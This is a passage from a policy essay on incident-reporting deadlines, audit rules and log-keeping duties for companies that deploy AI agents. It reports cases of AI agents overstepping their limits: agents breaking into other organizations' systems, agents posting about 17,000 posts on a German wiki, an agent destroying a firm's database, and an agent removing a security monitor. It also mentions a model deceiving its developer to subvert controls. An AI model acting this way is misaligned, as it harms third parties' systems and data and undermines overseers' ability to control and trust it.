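| GDPR, Article 33 | The company responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | A security breach that destroys, loses, alters or discloses personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of it |
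| SEC Form 8-K | The listed company tells the public | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| California's frontier AI act | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Fannie Mae's requirements | The lender tells Fannie Mae | Loss, alteration or exposure of confidential information, among others | 36 hours after identifying the incident |

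Destroying a ledger would rarely trigger the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false credit record might qualify if it led a lender to discriminate, but leaving a supplier unpaid for a month almost certainly would not.

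According to the German engineering association VDE, operators must also report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authority, or directly to the authority if they cannot reach the provider. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A provider that patches the model before reporting could break this rule, even if it only wanted to help.

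The GDPR matters more for ordinary company records because it covers accidental destruction and alteration. If PocketOS had served European rental firms, it would have had to tell them about the lost customer data without undue delay. Each firm would have had to assess the risk to its customers and, unless the risk was low, report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours. The firms would also have had to document the breach even if they did not report it. These duties would not apply if an agent deleted a file containing no personal data.

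Contracts can cover more incidents than the statutes do. The web page for Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement* counts accidental modification and deletion as incidents, along with "circumvention, disabling, or deactivation of security measures" that protect confidential information. A lender whose agent removed a monitor protecting borrowers' files would therefore have to report the removal within 36 hours, even if no data had leaked. Similar wording in other contracts would have covered the kind of failure that OpenAI found in October.

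All five reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident or makes some judgment about it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may never trigger them. Fannie Mae partly closes this gap by also starting its deadline when the company reasonably concludes that an incident *may* have occurred.

These rules also work badly when an agent damages somebody else's systems. Data breach laws generally require the organization that holds the data to report a breach. If a company's agent breaks into another firm, the firm that has to report may not have noticed, and the company that knows what its agent did may have no duty to tell anyone. When Anthropic reached two organizations in July that Claude models had broken into, neither had noticed. Australian public bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents entered could have been in the same position if they had not detected the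 access themselves.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI's handling of one episode shows how much it matters how a company classifies an incident. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI's agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers on May 24, 2026, and used it to share answers to tasks they were working on. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the posts. Visits from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, which looked like a person browsing, first appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day.

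OpenAI did not disclose any of this. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts and published a report on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. If OpenAI staff made the June 21 visits and understood what they saw, the company stayed silent for eleven weeks. The visits do not prove that staff understood, although the timing makes it likely that somebody at OpenAI intervened.

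OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what its developers intended, "largely as a research question", and so it described such behavior in research publications. It handled the attack on Hugging Face through its process for security incidents and disclosed it publicly the day after making the connection. The distinction has some justification, because a laboratory that issued a public notice for every odd result would make the important ones harder to notice. But the wiki's moderator had to clean up after the agents regardless of how OpenAI classified their behavior.

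No deadline in the table clearly applied. The posts did not injure anyone, and the wiki was not critical infrastructure. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The act defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sharing answers on an old wiki falls far short of that threshold. The researchers could reconstruct the incident because the wiki had kept an edit history of the deleted pages, which OpenAI did not control.

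In September, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behavior "in the coming weeks", and said that it was working on this with dozens of government agencies. It also said that it was still notifying parties its models had affected less significantly. A good framework would at least set a deadline for telling those parties, separate from any decision about telling the public. A short private message in June could have helped the wiki's moderator, even though there might still have been good reasons to delay a public report.

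A framework that OpenAI writes for itself would bind only OpenAI, and the company could later change it. Still, OpenAI has disclosed incidents faster since then. It disclosed its two October cases 17 and 14 days after they happened, although no outside party was affected and no law in the table plainly required it to.

### Who may inspect the records

Under the AI Act, a provider must hand over the logs it controls when a public authority makes a reasoned request, and operators must cooperate with the authorities. For most high-risk uses, however, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, with no outside auditor. The packaging supplier cannot demand the wholesaler's logs under these provisions, so it would have to sue or persuade an authority to request them.

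Rules for financial audits are much more developed, and they show how many details an audit depends on. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a committee of the listed company's board hires the auditor, rather than the managers whose work is being examined. The auditor may not sell the company some other services, such as bookkeeping, and the lead partner must leave the audit after five years. The PCAOB inspects the audit firms. These rules exist because auditors had come to depend on the companies they were checking.

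No rules this detailed apply yet to audits of AI systems, though some rules have begun to appear. California's AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll in a state registry. The registry would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. Customers could use it to check whether an auditor exists and has a record of complaints, but not whether the auditor had access to the right logs or knew to ask for a second record.

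On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies police themselves under the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

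The accord could still be useful. An outside auditor with real access might have asked in June why OpenAI's agents were posting on a German wiki. Customers and investors can also hold a company to a public promise, and California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state may treat a misleading statement about safety as an unfair business practice. But the audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can copy and who reads the report. The accord also covers only six very large companies, so it gives the wholesaler no way to check its own agent.

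### The burden on small operators

Smaller companies can reasonably object that they lack the staff to work out which of these rules apply to an agent. A bank has lawyers to do this, while the wholesaler has a head of accounts and an IT contractor. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a privacy professionals' association, notes that most mid-sized companies already have retention policies but often lack proof that the policy covers a particular AI system, and somebody who knows how to retrieve its logs. Human oversight raises the same problem, because a company needs to be able to say who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

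Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley supports the objection. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the duty to report on internal controls first applied. The duty raised audit fees and led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced the market value of small firms. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from having an auditor give an opinion on their controls, but not from having management assess them.

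The EU has also simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", through amendments in force since July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 26* still requires operators to keep logs for at least six months.

Storing the logs is probably the cheapest part of complying with these duties. If the accounts agent's log takes up 200 kilobytes per invoice, 60 invoices a day over 250 working days come to about 3 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Companies spend more on the staff hours needed to decide what to keep, protect the personal data in it, and answer auditors' questions. A rule requiring an outside audit of every agent would be hard to justify for a company that uses an agent to draft replies to customers.

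Exempting companies by size alone would miss small companies whose agents can destroy other people's records. PocketOS was small, and its lost database affected every rental firm that relied on it. A fairer rule would depend on what the agent can change. An operator whose agent only reads and drafts would have to keep very few records, while one whose agent can send money or delete customer files would have to keep the approvals, the bank statements and the accounting system's change history for as long as it keeps its accounts.

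The wholesaler already has most of those records. It mainly needs its software suppliers to make them complete and easy to export, and a supplier can do that once for thousands of customers. The law could put more of the duty on suppliers, as Article 12 already does for high-risk systems by requiring built-in logging.
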